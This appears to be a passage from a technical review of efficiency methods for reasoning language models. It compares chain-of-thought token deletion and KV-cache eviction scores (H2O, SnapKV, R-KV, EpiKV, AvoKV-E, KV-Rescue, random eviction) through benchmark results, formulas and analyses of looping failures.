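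Light thinning appears to improve accuracy. With a target of 0.9, the model also went from 40% to 50% on AIME 2024 and from 51.5% to 60.6% on GPQA-Diamond. The AIME gain is only three problems. The training set-up may also explain some of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues capped training sequences at 4,096 tokens, and the traces they used to train the reference model, which came from the same collection, averaged about 5,800. If the cap cut off the ends of long traces, thinning would have let more of them fit in full, including their answers.

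Heavy thinning looks worse when the trained models are compared with the same models before any of this training. In Fan and colleagues' test, the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.8% on MATH-500 and wrote 584 tokens per problem. The model trained on half-deleted traces scored 75.6% and wrote 2,036. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 71.2% before training in Fan and colleagues' test and 70.6% afterwards in Yuan and colleagues'. The two teams' test conditions may differ, but at a target of 0.5, training on the long traces seems to have given the models almost no benefit on MATH-500.

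On AIME 2024, which is harder, Qwen2.5-14B scored 40% with full traces, 33.3% when the target was to keep 70% of the tokens, and 10% when it was 50%. On these tests, about 20% of the tokens could be removed without lowering accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy fell fastest on the problems that needed the longest reasoning, so how much of a long trace can safely be removed depends heavily on the problems.

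### Models that lose the ability to stop

Surprisingly, the model's own traces nearly doubled in length after training on TokenSkip's shortened traces (last column of the table). Qwen2.5-7B's traces also nearly doubled, from 7,244 tokens to 13,595.

Yuan and colleagues found that models trained on TokenSkip traces tended to repeat the same phrases on difficult problems until they hit the output limit of 32,768 tokens. On one contest problem about a 13th root of unity, the model defined an expression *A*, simplified it modulo 8, wrote that this didn't help, and then repeated nearly the same line about *A* over and over.

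Yuan and colleagues suspect that LLMLingua-2 deletes the tokens that conclude the reasoning, so a model trained on the shortened traces never learns how to finish. LLMLingua-2 was trained on MeetingBank, a collection of meeting transcripts, so it had little chance to learn to keep the phrases a reasoning model uses when settling on an answer. They did not test this explanation by putting those tokens back. The sequence cap can't explain the difference between the methods, since it applied to both.

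Deleting tokens doesn't by itself make outputs longer. Yuan and colleagues also tried the original LLMLingua, an earlier method based on perplexity. At a target of 0.5, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote only 1,998 tokens per problem but scored just 53.6%.

Loops also can't account for all of TokenSkip's errors. Its responses averaged 9,824 tokens, so at most 30% can have reached the limit, but 52% of answers were wrong. Many responses must therefore have ended before the limit with a wrong answer or none. Yuan and colleagues report that most responses reached the limit in their length plots for Qwen2.5-7B at a keep fraction of 0.9. The average lengths rule that out for MATH-500, where at most 21% can have done so. Most responses could have reached the limit on AIME, but the model trained on full traces wrote just as much on that benchmark, so the deletions can't be the cause.

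Zeng and colleagues saw a similar failure with reinforcement learning that rewarded short answers. Training was stable until compression passed about 1.6× (a keep fraction of roughly 0.6). Then two small models, with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters, began to fill the 4,096-token limit with repetition, and accuracy fell to zero. The reward favoured short correct answers but did not penalise padding in wrong ones, so it did not discourage a failing model from repeating itself. A Llama model collapsed in the same way under ordinary reinforcement learning that did not reward brevity, so shortening is not the only possible cause.

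### Why long traces lose more

At a keep fraction of 0.5, TokenSkip lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 1.7 points on GSM8K and 42 points on MATH-500 after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Trace length is only one of several differences between the two results. MATH-500 is also harder, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty matters even for short traces.

The models also had different things to learn. In the GSM8K experiment, the model could already solve most problems and only had to drop words from a familiar style. In the other experiment, the model had to learn a new way of reasoning, with long stretches of checking and changes of approach, from thinned traces alone. If the deletions removed the words that mark those changes, the model would have to infer where one attempt ended and the next began.

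Errors are also more likely to build up in a long trace. An ambiguous fragment may do little harm in a 150-token trace, but a model that writes thousands of tokens has to read many of its own fragments correctly and then recognise that it has finished. This would explain why TokenSkip's outputs got longer as its training traces got shorter, though nobody has separated this explanation from the others.

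### Scorers trained on mathematics

Several methods from 2026 are designed to avoid deleting important symbols. Fan and colleagues had a model rewrite each solution more concisely, then pruned it with a version of LLMLingua-2 retrained on GPT-4's prunings of maths traces. Another model turned the pruned solutions back into fluent text for training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 58.0% with 39% of its usual tokens, while TokenSkip scored 50.4% with 57%. The 58.0% is still 13 points below the model's score before this training.

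Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, trained a scorer on about 30,000 maths traces from Qwen3-32B. The scorer had to keep or delete each formula whole, so it could not turn "1/3" into "1/". Every token in the trace could attend to the question during scoring. After training on the shortened traces and a round of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B used 73% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and gained 0.6 points.

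That result weakens any claim that a small model needs most of its trace, including one based on the collapse in TokenSkip's accuracy when Tang and colleagues kept only 20–30% of the tokens. But the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers as well as short ones, and it let the model choose what fraction of tokens to keep for each question, so we can't attribute the gain to better deletions alone. The same ambiguity applies to Kontonis and colleagues' summaries, which also recovered their accuracy after reinforcement learning.

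Zhao and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of scorers because they kept the traces and the training recipe fixed. On GSM8K, when they ranked tokens by the attention they received from the answer, Qwen2.5-7B lost 45.2% of its accuracy, about ten times its loss with TokenSkip and more than with any other scorer. Mistral-7B lost 32.6% with the same ranking and 39.5% with surprisal. On MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, with other models, the attention ranking reduced accuracy by only 3.4–6.7%.

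A similar ranking worked well for Guo and colleagues, but their model only had to answer from the remaining tokens, possibly by copying a result stated there. Zhao and colleagues' models had to learn to write such reduced traces, and a model doesn't learn how to reach a result from a trace that keeps little else.

### What successful training shows about reading

Suppose a model trained with TokenSkip solves the Marcus problem by writing "26 - 5 21". That model doesn't need the equals sign to produce 21, but the original model may still have attended to it every time it worked out a result. Training changes the weights, and the trained model can learn to use the 5 instead. To find out what the original model reads, researchers have to test that model, for example by blocking attention to the equals sign, as *Thought Anchors* did with whole sentences.

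The trained model also doesn't have to omit the same tokens that the researchers deleted. Zhao and colleagues tested keep fractions from 0.5 to 0.9, which average 0.7, so exact imitation would have shortened the traces by about 30%. With their own scoring method, Qwen2.5-7B's traces on GSM8K were 21% shorter, and Mistral-7B's only 13%. The models may have put back some of the deleted tokens, which accuracy figures alone would not show.

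A trace can also have fewer tokens without losing any words. For example, *Shorthand for Thought* shortens traces by adding new tokens to a model's vocabulary, each of which stands for a phrase that the model uses often.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the original model. It deletes tokens from the traces of six reasoning models and has the same models answer immediately, without retraining. In one condition, the model processes the shortened trace from scratch. In the other, the researchers run the full trace through the model, save the internal vectors of the remaining tokens at every layer, and have the model answer using those vectors.

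On maths problems, keeping only the tokens that contain digits worked badly when the model processed them afresh. Keeping the same tokens with their original vectors, computed from the full trace, almost restored full accuracy on AIME 2025, although these tokens made up only 10–20% of the trace. The text was identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from information the vectors held about the surrounding words. The original models had read those words, though a model trained on the shortened traces might manage without them.

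Part of the recovery could come from the last few numbers, whose vectors may already hold the final answer. But keeping sentence endings and line breaks instead, which also occur late in the trace, did far worse than keeping random tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, where the reasoning depends less on numbers, keeping numbers was no better than keeping random tokens, even with the original vectors.

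## Evicting tokens by importance score: how small the cache can get and how runs fail

Eviction tests the original model rather than a retrained one. To find out how much of the cache the model needs, researchers lower the budget K until accuracy falls. On competition maths, evicting tokens by the better importance scores can shrink the cache to roughly a third of a typical trace while lowering accuracy by a few points at most. With smaller caches, many runs get stuck and never answer.

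### How H2O, SnapKV and R-KV score a token

H2O adds up all the attention an entry has received. SnapKV counts only the attention from the latest *w* tokens. In one head, let α<sub>t,i</sub> be the attention weight that token *t* gives to entry *i*, and let *T* be the newest token. Then the two scores are:

$$S_i^{\text{H2O}}=\sum_{t=i}^{T}\alpha_{t,i},\qquad S_i^{\text{SnapKV}}=\sum_{t=T-w+1}^{T}\alpha_{t,i}$$

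Both methods also protect some recent entries, which have had little time to collect attention.

R-KV, which Cai and colleagues designed for reasoning traces in 2025, combines recent attention with a penalty for near-duplicates:

$$S_i^{\text{R-KV}}=\lambda I_i-(1-\lambda)R_i$$

Here *I* is the attention the entry receives from the most recent tokens, and *R* measures how closely its key resembles other keys in the cache. *R* is usually based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The standard setting is λ = 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the penalty.

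Suppose the model has written "42 + 84 = 126. 126 × 4 = 504." and is about to subtract 5. The table gives invented figures for four cached tokens, where *R* is the similarity between a token's key and the nearest other key.

| Token | Earlier attention | Recent attention | Nearest-key similarity | H2O | SnapKV | R-KV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| first 126 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.80 |
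| second 126 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.79 |
| 504 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.18 |

With room for two entries, H2O keeps 84 and the first 126, which have been in the cache longest, and evicts 504, which the model needs next. SnapKV keeps 504 and the second 126. The R-KV formula keeps 84 and 504 and evicts both copies of 126 because they are near-duplicates. That does no harm here, but a practical version needs an extra rule to keep one copy of a repeated value.

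The penalty only makes sense if traces repeat themselves, and they often do. *EPIKV* (Kolawole and Smith, 2026) includes a complete trace in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B finds the perimeter of a hexagon made of six triangles. The model derives the side length from 3*s* = 21 four times before it finishes reasoning. Removing a similar term from the *AvoKV-E* score lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 6–8 points at each of three budgets, which also supports the penalty. However, two different numbers in similar sentences could have similar keys, and the penalty would then treat one as a substitute for the other.

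### Eight benchmarks, five methods

Liu and colleagues compared these methods in December 2025, along with StreamingLLM and KNorm, which don't track attention. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. KNorm evicts the entries with the longest key vectors, because entries with short key vectors tend to receive more attention. SnapKV normally compresses only the prompt, so the team built a version called SnapKV-D that repeats the scoring every 128 steps during generation.

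The experiments covered one ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B, and four reasoning models, with cache budgets of 128 to 512 entries and at most 2,048 new tokens per question. The test sets were GSM8K and MATH-500 for maths, DROP and ReClor for reading comprehension, StrategyQA and FOLIO for logic, and CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA for common sense. The largest model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, ran only on the maths sets. Each figure comes from two random samples of 100 questions. The table gives the distilled Llama model's accuracy in per cent.

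| Method | GSM8K, K=128 | GSM8K, K=512 | MATH-500, K=128 | MATH-500, K=512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 70 | 70 | 46 | 46 |
| SnapKV-D | 72 | 72 | 42 | 41 |
| H2O | 37 | 61 | 20 | 36 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 | 3 | 29 |
| R-KV | 5 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| KNorm | 0 | 28 | 0 | 6 |

For the reasoning models, SnapKV-D usually came first and H2O second, although H2O did best on StrategyQA at most budgets. For the ordinary model, no method was consistently best. On GSM8K at K=512, StreamingLLM scored 87% and full attention scored 88%.

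The success of SnapKV-D suggests that recent attention is a better guide than total attention, as the example with 504 would lead us to expect. Surprisingly, though, its scores hardly change between 128 and 512 entries. This is partly because it evicts only every 128 steps, so with a nominal budget of 128 the cache can grow to about 256 entries between evictions.

The limit of 2,048 tokens probably matters more. With full attention, the distilled Llama model wrote 1,727 tokens on average on MATH-500 and solved 46%. Kolawole and Smith allowed 8,192 tokens and measured about 70% for the same model. Under the low limit, the model can solve mostly problems with short solutions, where eviction has less time to cause errors.

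Eviction also tended to lengthen the output. Averaged over the four budgets, the distilled Llama model wrote 1,764 tokens on MATH-500 with H2O, 1,790 with SnapKV-D and 2,001 with KNorm, although StreamingLLM shortened the output to 1,655. KNorm's average is almost at the output limit, so these figures understate the full effect. In one published example with KNorm, the model keeps redefining the value of a sticker in terms of buttons and never reaches an answer. A smaller cache can therefore require more computation, because a stuck model keeps generating tokens.

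Liu and colleagues' figures offer little support for their argument that attention-based methods outperform others because they keep critical tokens, such as names and quantities from the question. With the distilled Llama model on GSM8K at K=128, SnapKV-D scored 72% and KNorm scored 0%, although both retained 68.1% of the critical tokens. The measure is also hard to interpret, because the full cache discards nothing and yet retained only 75.6%.

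### How the same method can score 2% or 77%

R-KV was designed for reasoning traces, so its place near the bottom is odd, and its results vary widely between teams. With the distilled Llama model on MATH-500 and a cache of 512 entries, it scored 2% in Liu and colleagues' benchmark (output limit 2,048 tokens), 45.1% in Kolawole and Smith's tests (8,192) and 76.6% in *AvoKV-E* (about 32,000). The *AvoKV-E* team also sampled tokens at random, whereas the other two teams always took the most probable one.

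Those differences alone can't explain a score of 2%, since full attention scored 46% under the same conditions. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team implemented the method. Kolawole and Smith, for example, average R-KV's importance scores over all heads and layers and evict the same tokens everywhere, whereas the original method chooses tokens separately in each head.

Whether an eviction method works can depend on how it numbers the remaining tokens. A model encodes each token's position in its key and query, so that an attention head can use the distance between two tokens. After an eviction, the method can keep the remaining entries' original positions or renumber them to close the gaps. Renumbering can give adjacent positions to tokens that were thousands of steps apart.

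Kolawole and Smith ran H2O on 100 MATH-500 problems, once with the original token positions and once with renumbered ones. At K=512, it scored 61% with the original positions and 1% with renumbered ones, and every renumbered run continued to the 8,192-token limit. At K=1024, the scores were 72% and 5%, and 93 of the renumbered runs stopped without writing anything. The two sets of runs used different hardware, but that normally changes accuracy by only a few points.

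Hu and colleagues saw H2O loop until the token limit and attributed this to the loss of milestone tokens, but renumbering token positions, as several public implementations do, causes the same looping. Another team's evaluation code penalises repeated words for every method, which hides loops. Accuracy figures for eviction methods are therefore comparable only within one study.

### Finding important passages by overwriting them

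A score is easier to judge with an independent measure of which tokens matter. Kolawole and Smith built one from traces that had led the distilled Llama model to a correct answer:

1. Overwrite a window of 32 tokens with filler, which keeps the trace the same length.
2. Have the model process the altered text and write a new answer of up to 512 tokens.
3. Label the window important if the answer changes.
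4. Move the window 16 tokens along and repeat.

One problem asks how many positive divisors 196 has. Only 3 of the 62 windows changed the answer when overwritten. One covered the sentence in which the model decides to count divisors from the exponents of the prime factors, and the other two covered its conclusion that the answer is 9. Overwriting the factorisation did not change the answer, presumably because the model could redo it or read the result elsewhere.

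The first filler was the token that marks the end of a text, which may have prompted the model to stop early. It changed the answer for 17.6% of windows, while three neutral fillers changed it for 11–12%. So the model could do without almost nine in ten windows, but only one at a time. The labels measure whether the model can recover its answer without a passage, and it may normally reread passages it can do without.

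Kolawole and Smith then looked for signals that predict these labels. At each layer, the model represents a token as a long vector called a hidden state. The size of the change from one token to the next is

$$g_l(t)=\lVert h_l(t)-h_l(t-1)\rVert_2$$

where *h*<sub>l</sub>(*t*) is the hidden state of token *t* in layer *l*. In layers 7–13 of the 32, larger changes went with more important tokens. In layers 18–25, they went with less important ones. Kolawole and Smith suggest that the middle layers retrieve and combine facts, while the later layers mainly prepare the next word, so a big change there marks fluent, predictable text.

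Their hidden-state score uses one layer from each group:

$$s(t)=z_{10}(t)-z_{21}(t)$$

Each *z* measures how many standard deviations the change at token *t* is from the average over the last 64 tokens. If the change in layer 10 is 50, against a recent average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, then *z*<sub>10</sub> is 2. This correction matters because the changes drift steadily up or down over a long trace, regardless of the tokens' content.

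The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the importance labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Signal | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention received (H2O's score) | 0.050 | −0.011 |
| Change in layer 10 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Change in layer 21 | −0.109 | −0.227 |
| Attention entropy (how spread out attention is) | 0.176 | −0.139 |
| Variance of the key vector | 0.214 | −0.022 |

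The hidden-state changes correlate with importance more strongly than total attention does, but every correlation is weak. The MATH-500 figures come from about 78 traces, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.11, and the AIME figures come from 8. On MATH-500, attention entropy and key variance correlated more strongly than either hidden-state change. With random tokens as filler, the average correlation for layers 7–13 fell from 0.077 to 0.019. On GSM8K, layer 10 had a slightly negative correlation. A score that depends this much on the filler and the benchmark is probably not a general marker of important reasoning.

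### Ranking entries by what recent tokens read

Kolawole and Smith's full eviction method, EpiKV, runs every 128 steps when the cache is over budget. It always keeps the prompt and the 128 most recent tokens, and chooses the rest as follows:

1. Divide the other entries into segments of 128.
2. Sort the segments into three classes by the variance of their keys, and let each keep at most 64, 32 or 8 entries depending on its class.
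3. Within each segment, keep the entries with the highest recent relevance *r*.
4. If there is room left in the budget, fill it with the evicted entries that have the highest *r*.

Recent relevance is the average attention that the last eight tokens give to entry *j* in a single layer:

$$r_j=\frac{1}{8H}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{h}_{t_i,j}$$

Here *H* is the number of heads. EpiKV's score is close to SnapKV's with a window of eight. The main difference is practical. Storing the full table of attention weights can exhaust the memory of an 80 GB processor on a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Fast attention software avoids storing it, so EpiKV recomputes only the few weights it needs.

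The published steps don't use the hidden-state score *s* to choose entries, although the abstract describes EpiKV as combining the two signals. Only a simpler version, which also skips step 4, ranks tokens by *s*. The full method's accuracy is therefore evidence for recent relevance, not for hidden-state changes. The table calls the simpler version "fixed score" because *s* never changes after the model generates a token. Accuracies are percentages on 495 MATH-500 problems.

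| Method | Llama, K=512 | Llama, K=1024 | Llama, K=4096 | Qwen, K=512 | Qwen, K=1024 | Qwen, K=4096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| EpiKV | 66.5 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Fixed score | 57.8 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.8 |
| RaaS | 64.8 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| H2O | 56.6 | 66.7 | 72.3 | 52.5 | 65.3 | 71.3 |
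| R-KV | 45.1 | 60.2 | 72.5 | 30.1 | 60.0 | 73.9 |

The Llama and Qwen models are both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On one subset of problems, the Llama model wrote about 3,000 tokens on average with full attention, so a cache of K=1024 tokens holds about a third of that and K=512 about a sixth. With the Llama model, EpiKV had no measurable loss at K=1024 and lost 3.4 points at K=512. With the Qwen model, it lost 3.8 points at K=1024 and 12.9 at K=512.

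RaaS, which evicts the entry that has gone longest without being read, was about as accurate as EpiKV on Llama at every budget. Both use current attention, and both clearly beat H2O at the smallest budget.

EpiKV's lead over RaaS on Qwen is harder to interpret. At K=4096, all the attention-based methods scored between 68.5% and 73.9%, although about three-quarters of the full-attention runs fit in a cache of that size. Those methods used a different attention routine from EpiKV and the full-attention runs. Small numerical differences can change the course of a long trace, so the routine may explain part of the gap. A full-attention run on Qwen with the other routine would show whether it does.

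Results on harder tests are less informative. On 90 AIME problems, the Llama model with full attention scored 26.7%, and 61% of its runs were unfinished at 16,384 tokens. No method differed reliably from the fixed-score version on these problems after correcting for the number of comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama with full attention scored 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

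### Most of the added errors are runs that never answer

Kolawole and Smith divided each method's errors into runs that hit the token limit without an answer and runs that finished with a wrong one. The table shows the counts for the same 495 problems at K=1024. ThinKV gives segments different budgets according to the kind of reasoning they contain.

| Method | Llama: hit the limit | Llama: finished wrong | Qwen: hit the limit | Qwen: finished wrong |
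|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| Fixed score | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| ThinKV | 158 | 143 | 191 | 153 |

On Qwen, H2O had 69 more unfinished runs than full attention, but one fewer wrong answer. ThinKV, the main exception, greatly increased both kinds of error. Kolawole and Smith had to implement it themselves, so the original might behave differently.

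Eviction can disrupt the reasoning even when the number of wrong answers stays similar. On Llama, RaaS and full attention both made 149 errors, but each solved 42 problems that the other missed. Of the 42 that RaaS missed, 31 were unfinished and 11 ended in a wrong answer. So eviction does cause some wrong answers, but they are offset by other problems that go from wrong to right. It can also leave a run unfinished that would otherwise have ended in a wrong answer.

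In one problem, the model has to find the smallest multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. Under the fixed score, it found the correct answer, 2220, about halfway through its output. It then repeated "which is 2220" 279 times and wrote the digit 2 until it reached the limit. Under EpiKV, it checked that 2220 ÷ 30 = 74 and stopped after 3,505 tokens. A run marked incorrect can therefore contain a correct solution that the model failed to submit.

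Some runs hit the limit only because they are long. Doubling it to 16,384 tokens on 100 problems still left 18 of 23 unfinished runs incomplete under the fixed score and 10 of 16 under EpiKV. The extra tokens produced only two or three more correct answers. Most of the unfinished runs seem to be stuck, but the share is lower for EpiKV.

The figures in *AvoKV-E* fit the same pattern, with a much higher limit and random sampling. *AvoKV-E* reports accuracy and the number of runs that hit the limit for four eviction methods, using the distilled Llama model on 500 MATH-500 problems. Assuming no run that hit the limit counted as correct, each method had 30 to 39 runs that finished with a wrong answer at budgets of 512 and 1,024. The methods differed more in unfinished runs, which ranged from 55 to 92 at a budget of 512.

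At K=256, each method produced 51 to 62 finished runs with wrong answers and 102 to 119 unfinished runs. Both kinds of error increase when the cache gets small enough, so the claim that eviction mainly causes loops applies to moderate budgets.

### Why keeping more tokens can make looping worse

The fixed-score version often leaves part of its budget unused because of the limits on each segment. Kolawole and Smith tried filling the spare room with the evicted tokens that had the next-highest fixed scores. On 100 problems with the Llama model at K=1024, unfinished runs rose from 23 to 38, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. When they ranked entries by recent relevance and filled the same space, only 16 runs were unfinished and accuracy was 76%.

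The extra tokens increased the number of unfinished runs in three of the four settings and left it unchanged in the other. The changes in accuracy from filling by the fixed score were too small to be reliable, and in one setting accuracy rose. Ranking by recent relevance without filling the spare room didn't reliably help either, and only doing both produced a clear gain.

A fixed score measures how important a token seemed when the model wrote it. An equation can deserve a high score while the model is solving it and still have that score 2,000 tokens later, when it is useless. A cache filled by that score therefore accumulates tokens the model no longer uses.

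Stale tokens can't be harmful by themselves, however, because the full cache contains all of them and produces fewer loops. The full cache also contains the entries the model needs. When those are evicted, their attention weight goes to the entries that remain. If many of these are old statements of a result, the model may attend to them and state the result again. The restatement then joins the protected recent tokens, which makes another repetition more likely.

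That account would explain why recent relevance helps. If the latest tokens attend to the condition that a candidate answer has to meet, EpiKV keeps that condition in the cache, and the model can finish its check. But nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could record which entries a model attends to just before it starts to loop, then restore the missing entries that full attention would have read, to see whether their absence causes the loop.

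Recent relevance doesn't fully explain EpiKV's results. RaaS also tracks current attention, but it left 99 Qwen runs unfinished, against 73 for EpiKV. On 100 problems with the fixed score, removing the segment limits lowered accuracy by 8–9 points on Llama and 7–11 on Qwen at K=512 and K=1024. Keeping some tokens from every part of the trace, instead of letting a few stretches fill the cache, therefore seems to help.

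Another explanation for the loops, from *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, is the loss of a small number of entries with abnormally large values. Kolawole and Smith tested this by protecting the eight entries with the largest range of values while keeping the total number of entries fixed. On 100 problems at K=1024, accuracy stayed at 66% and unfinished runs went from 23 to 25. This is reasonable evidence that large values don't explain these particular loops. It is weak evidence against the original method, which combines the protection rule with random eviction that Kolawole and Smith didn't test.

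### Entries that get little attention but have large values

*AvoKV-E* (October 2026) also argues that values matter, but focuses on entries that recent tokens have barely read. It removed entries one at a time from finished maths traces and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. Damaging removals were over-represented by a factor of 2.4 among entries with little attention and large values. Scoring entries immediately would also penalise those that tokens read only after a delay.

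AvoKV-E therefore protects the newest 8 to 32 tokens and gives each older entry a score with three parts:

$$S_i=0.1\,N(p_i)-0.9\,N(r_i)+0.05\,N(b_i)$$

Here *p* is the attention from the last eight tokens, *r* is the similarity to the nearest other key, and *b* is the length of the value vector relative to the median. *N* replaces each quantity with the entry's rank among the candidates, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, which puts all three on the same scale. In the paper's example, the method must keep two of four tokens.

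| Token | Attention rank | Similarity rank | Value rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.42 |
| cook | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| dinner | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.40 |
| myself | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.80 |

The method keeps "cook" and "dinner". Without the value term, "dinner" would score −0.45 and the method would keep "I" instead. The value term has a weight of only 0.05, so it can decide close cases but can't save an entry whose key is highly redundant.

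On MATH-500 with the distilled Llama model, AvoKV-E scored 68.4%, 81.4% and 82.6% at budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024. Removing the value term lowered these scores by 1.6, 2.6 and 2.6 points, and removing the extra delay lowered them by 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6. The losses appear at every budget, but each is only 8 to 13 problems out of 500, with one random sample per problem. A single score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so repeated runs would be useful. The redundancy penalty, which AvoKV-E shares with R-KV, mattered much more.

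A separate test scored 5,440 entries from 30 AIME traces and checked whether the scores picked out the entries whose removal did the most damage. Attention alone gave a damaging entry a higher score than a harmless one 89.1% of the time, and the full AvoKV-E score did so 90.1% of the time, so the other parts of the score added little. This can be consistent with the weak correlation that Kolawole and Smith found for total attention, because the two tests measure different effects. The AvoKV-E test measures how the model's upcoming predictions change after it loses one entry, while the overwriting test measures whether the final answer changes. A token can affect what the model writes next without affecting its final answer.

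### Recovering lost accuracy with a second model

If eviction mainly removes information, giving the model access to that information again should restore its accuracy. KV-Rescue (Cheong et al., August 2026) does this with a small helper model that keeps its full cache. The main tests use Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters as the large model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the helper.

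Cheong and colleagues first compared a large model under eviction with the small model under full attention. The two often failed on different problems. With a cache budget of 128 entries, choosing the correct answer whenever either model produced one would have recovered 79% of the accuracy that the large model lost to eviction. This is an upper limit because it requires knowing which answer is correct, but it suggests that the small model could help the large one.

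KV-Rescue combines the models one reasoning step at a time:

1. Both models write one or more candidate next steps, the large one from its evicted cache and the helper from the full text.
2. A detector stops a candidate from the large model if it becomes incoherent or repetitive.
3. A third model, trained to grade reasoning steps, picks the best remaining candidate.
4. Both models read that step, and the process repeats.

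The detector tests for incoherence and repetition. Incoherent text has high entropy, which means the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Repetitive text compresses well, so the detector compresses the latest stretch and checks whether it shrinks to less than 18% of its original size.

KV-Rescue recovered 87% of the accuracy lost at a budget of 64, averaged over five maths benchmarks and both large models. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, with eight candidates from each model at every step. "Runaway" means the run lasted at least 256 steps and ended in a wrong answer or no answer.

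| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Runaway runs (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache, no helper | 84.0 | 2.4 | 27 |
| Budget 64, no helper | 52.8 | 13.4 | 114 |
| Budget 64, with helper | 81.8 | 2.8 | 36 |
| Budget 64, with helper and detector | 82.2 | 0.2 | 21 |

The helper accounts for almost all the recovery, and the detector mainly saves computation. Sampling more candidates from the model with the evicted cache alone did not close the gap, because every candidate came from the same incomplete cache.

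Runaway runs rose by 11 points while accuracy fell by 31, so loops explain only part of the loss. The definition of a runaway run may miss some cases, since a few very long steps can also use up the token limit. But the budget is much smaller than K=1024, and ordinary wrong answers become more common when the cache is that small, as in the *AvoKV-E* figures.

With a budget of 64, the cache holds up to 192 entries once the protected recent tokens are included. The compression is only about 3.5×, because the model writes about 670 tokens per problem on MATH-500 with the full cache. The models also write short solutions in one pass, so the results may not carry over to traces with thousands of tokens of checking.

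Cheong and colleagues attribute the loss from eviction to missing information rather than a lack of ability. The recovery supports that but doesn't isolate missing information as the cause, because the helper also has different weights and writes 33% of the chosen steps at a budget of 64, compared with 17% at 512. Running the same helper with an evicted cache would show how much of the gain comes from its access to the full text.

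In one published example, the large model, with tokens evicted from its cache, stops solving for the quantity the question asks for. The helper solves for the right quantity but makes an error in the derivation. Alternating between the two gives the correct answer. R-KV doesn't automatically protect the prompt, so it may have evicted part of the question.

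## Evicting tokens at random: the question is fragile, the reasoning is repeated

Most tests of eviction compare one importance score with another, so they can't show how much any score contributes. Measuring that requires a control with no score, which Wang and colleagues built in September 2026. Their method, Random Attention, keeps the prompt and evicts tokens at random from the rest of the cache. It was about as accurate as the best score-based method they tested, but less accurate than full attention.

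### How the random draw works

In the models Wang and colleagues used, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Eviction acts on each of these shared sets, called a key-value head, and Qwen3-4B has eight of them in every layer. Once the cache is full, the method runs every 64 tokens:

1. Keep the whole prompt, including the system instructions and the formatting around the question.
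2. Keep the 64 most recent tokens.
3. In each key-value head, give every other entry a random number.
4. Keep the entries with the highest numbers until the head reaches its budget K, which includes the prompt but not the 64 recent tokens. Evict the others.

Each head draws its own new set of random numbers at every eviction. At a budget of 1,024, an entry has about a 0.94 chance of surviving each eviction, so its chance of surviving *n* evictions is 0.94<sup>n</sup>. Half the entries from any stretch of the trace are gone after about 11 evictions, or roughly 700 tokens.

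Each draw gives all older trace tokens the same chance of eviction, but more of the newer ones among them survive because they have been through fewer draws. In logs of Qwen3-4B runs on MATH-500, a head still held 19% of the tokens that were between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens old.

### Results on six tasks

Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Phi-4-reasoning. The six tasks were MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, and 60 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Budgets ranged from 1,024 to 4,096 entries per head, about a third of a typical trace for code and a quarter for the other tasks. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

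Besides SnapKV and R-KV, the comparison includes two newer methods. VaSE, from *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, reserves part of the budget for entries with the largest value range (the gap between the highest and lowest numbers in the value vector). It fills the rest by sampling entries at random, with probabilities that depend on their recent attention.

The other method, TriAttention, predicts attention instead of recording it. These models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, so how well a query matches a key changes with the distance between them. TriAttention computes an average query for each head in advance from sample text. It then estimates how strongly that query would match each stored key at distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 65,536 tokens, and keeps the keys with the highest average match. It never evicts the prompt.

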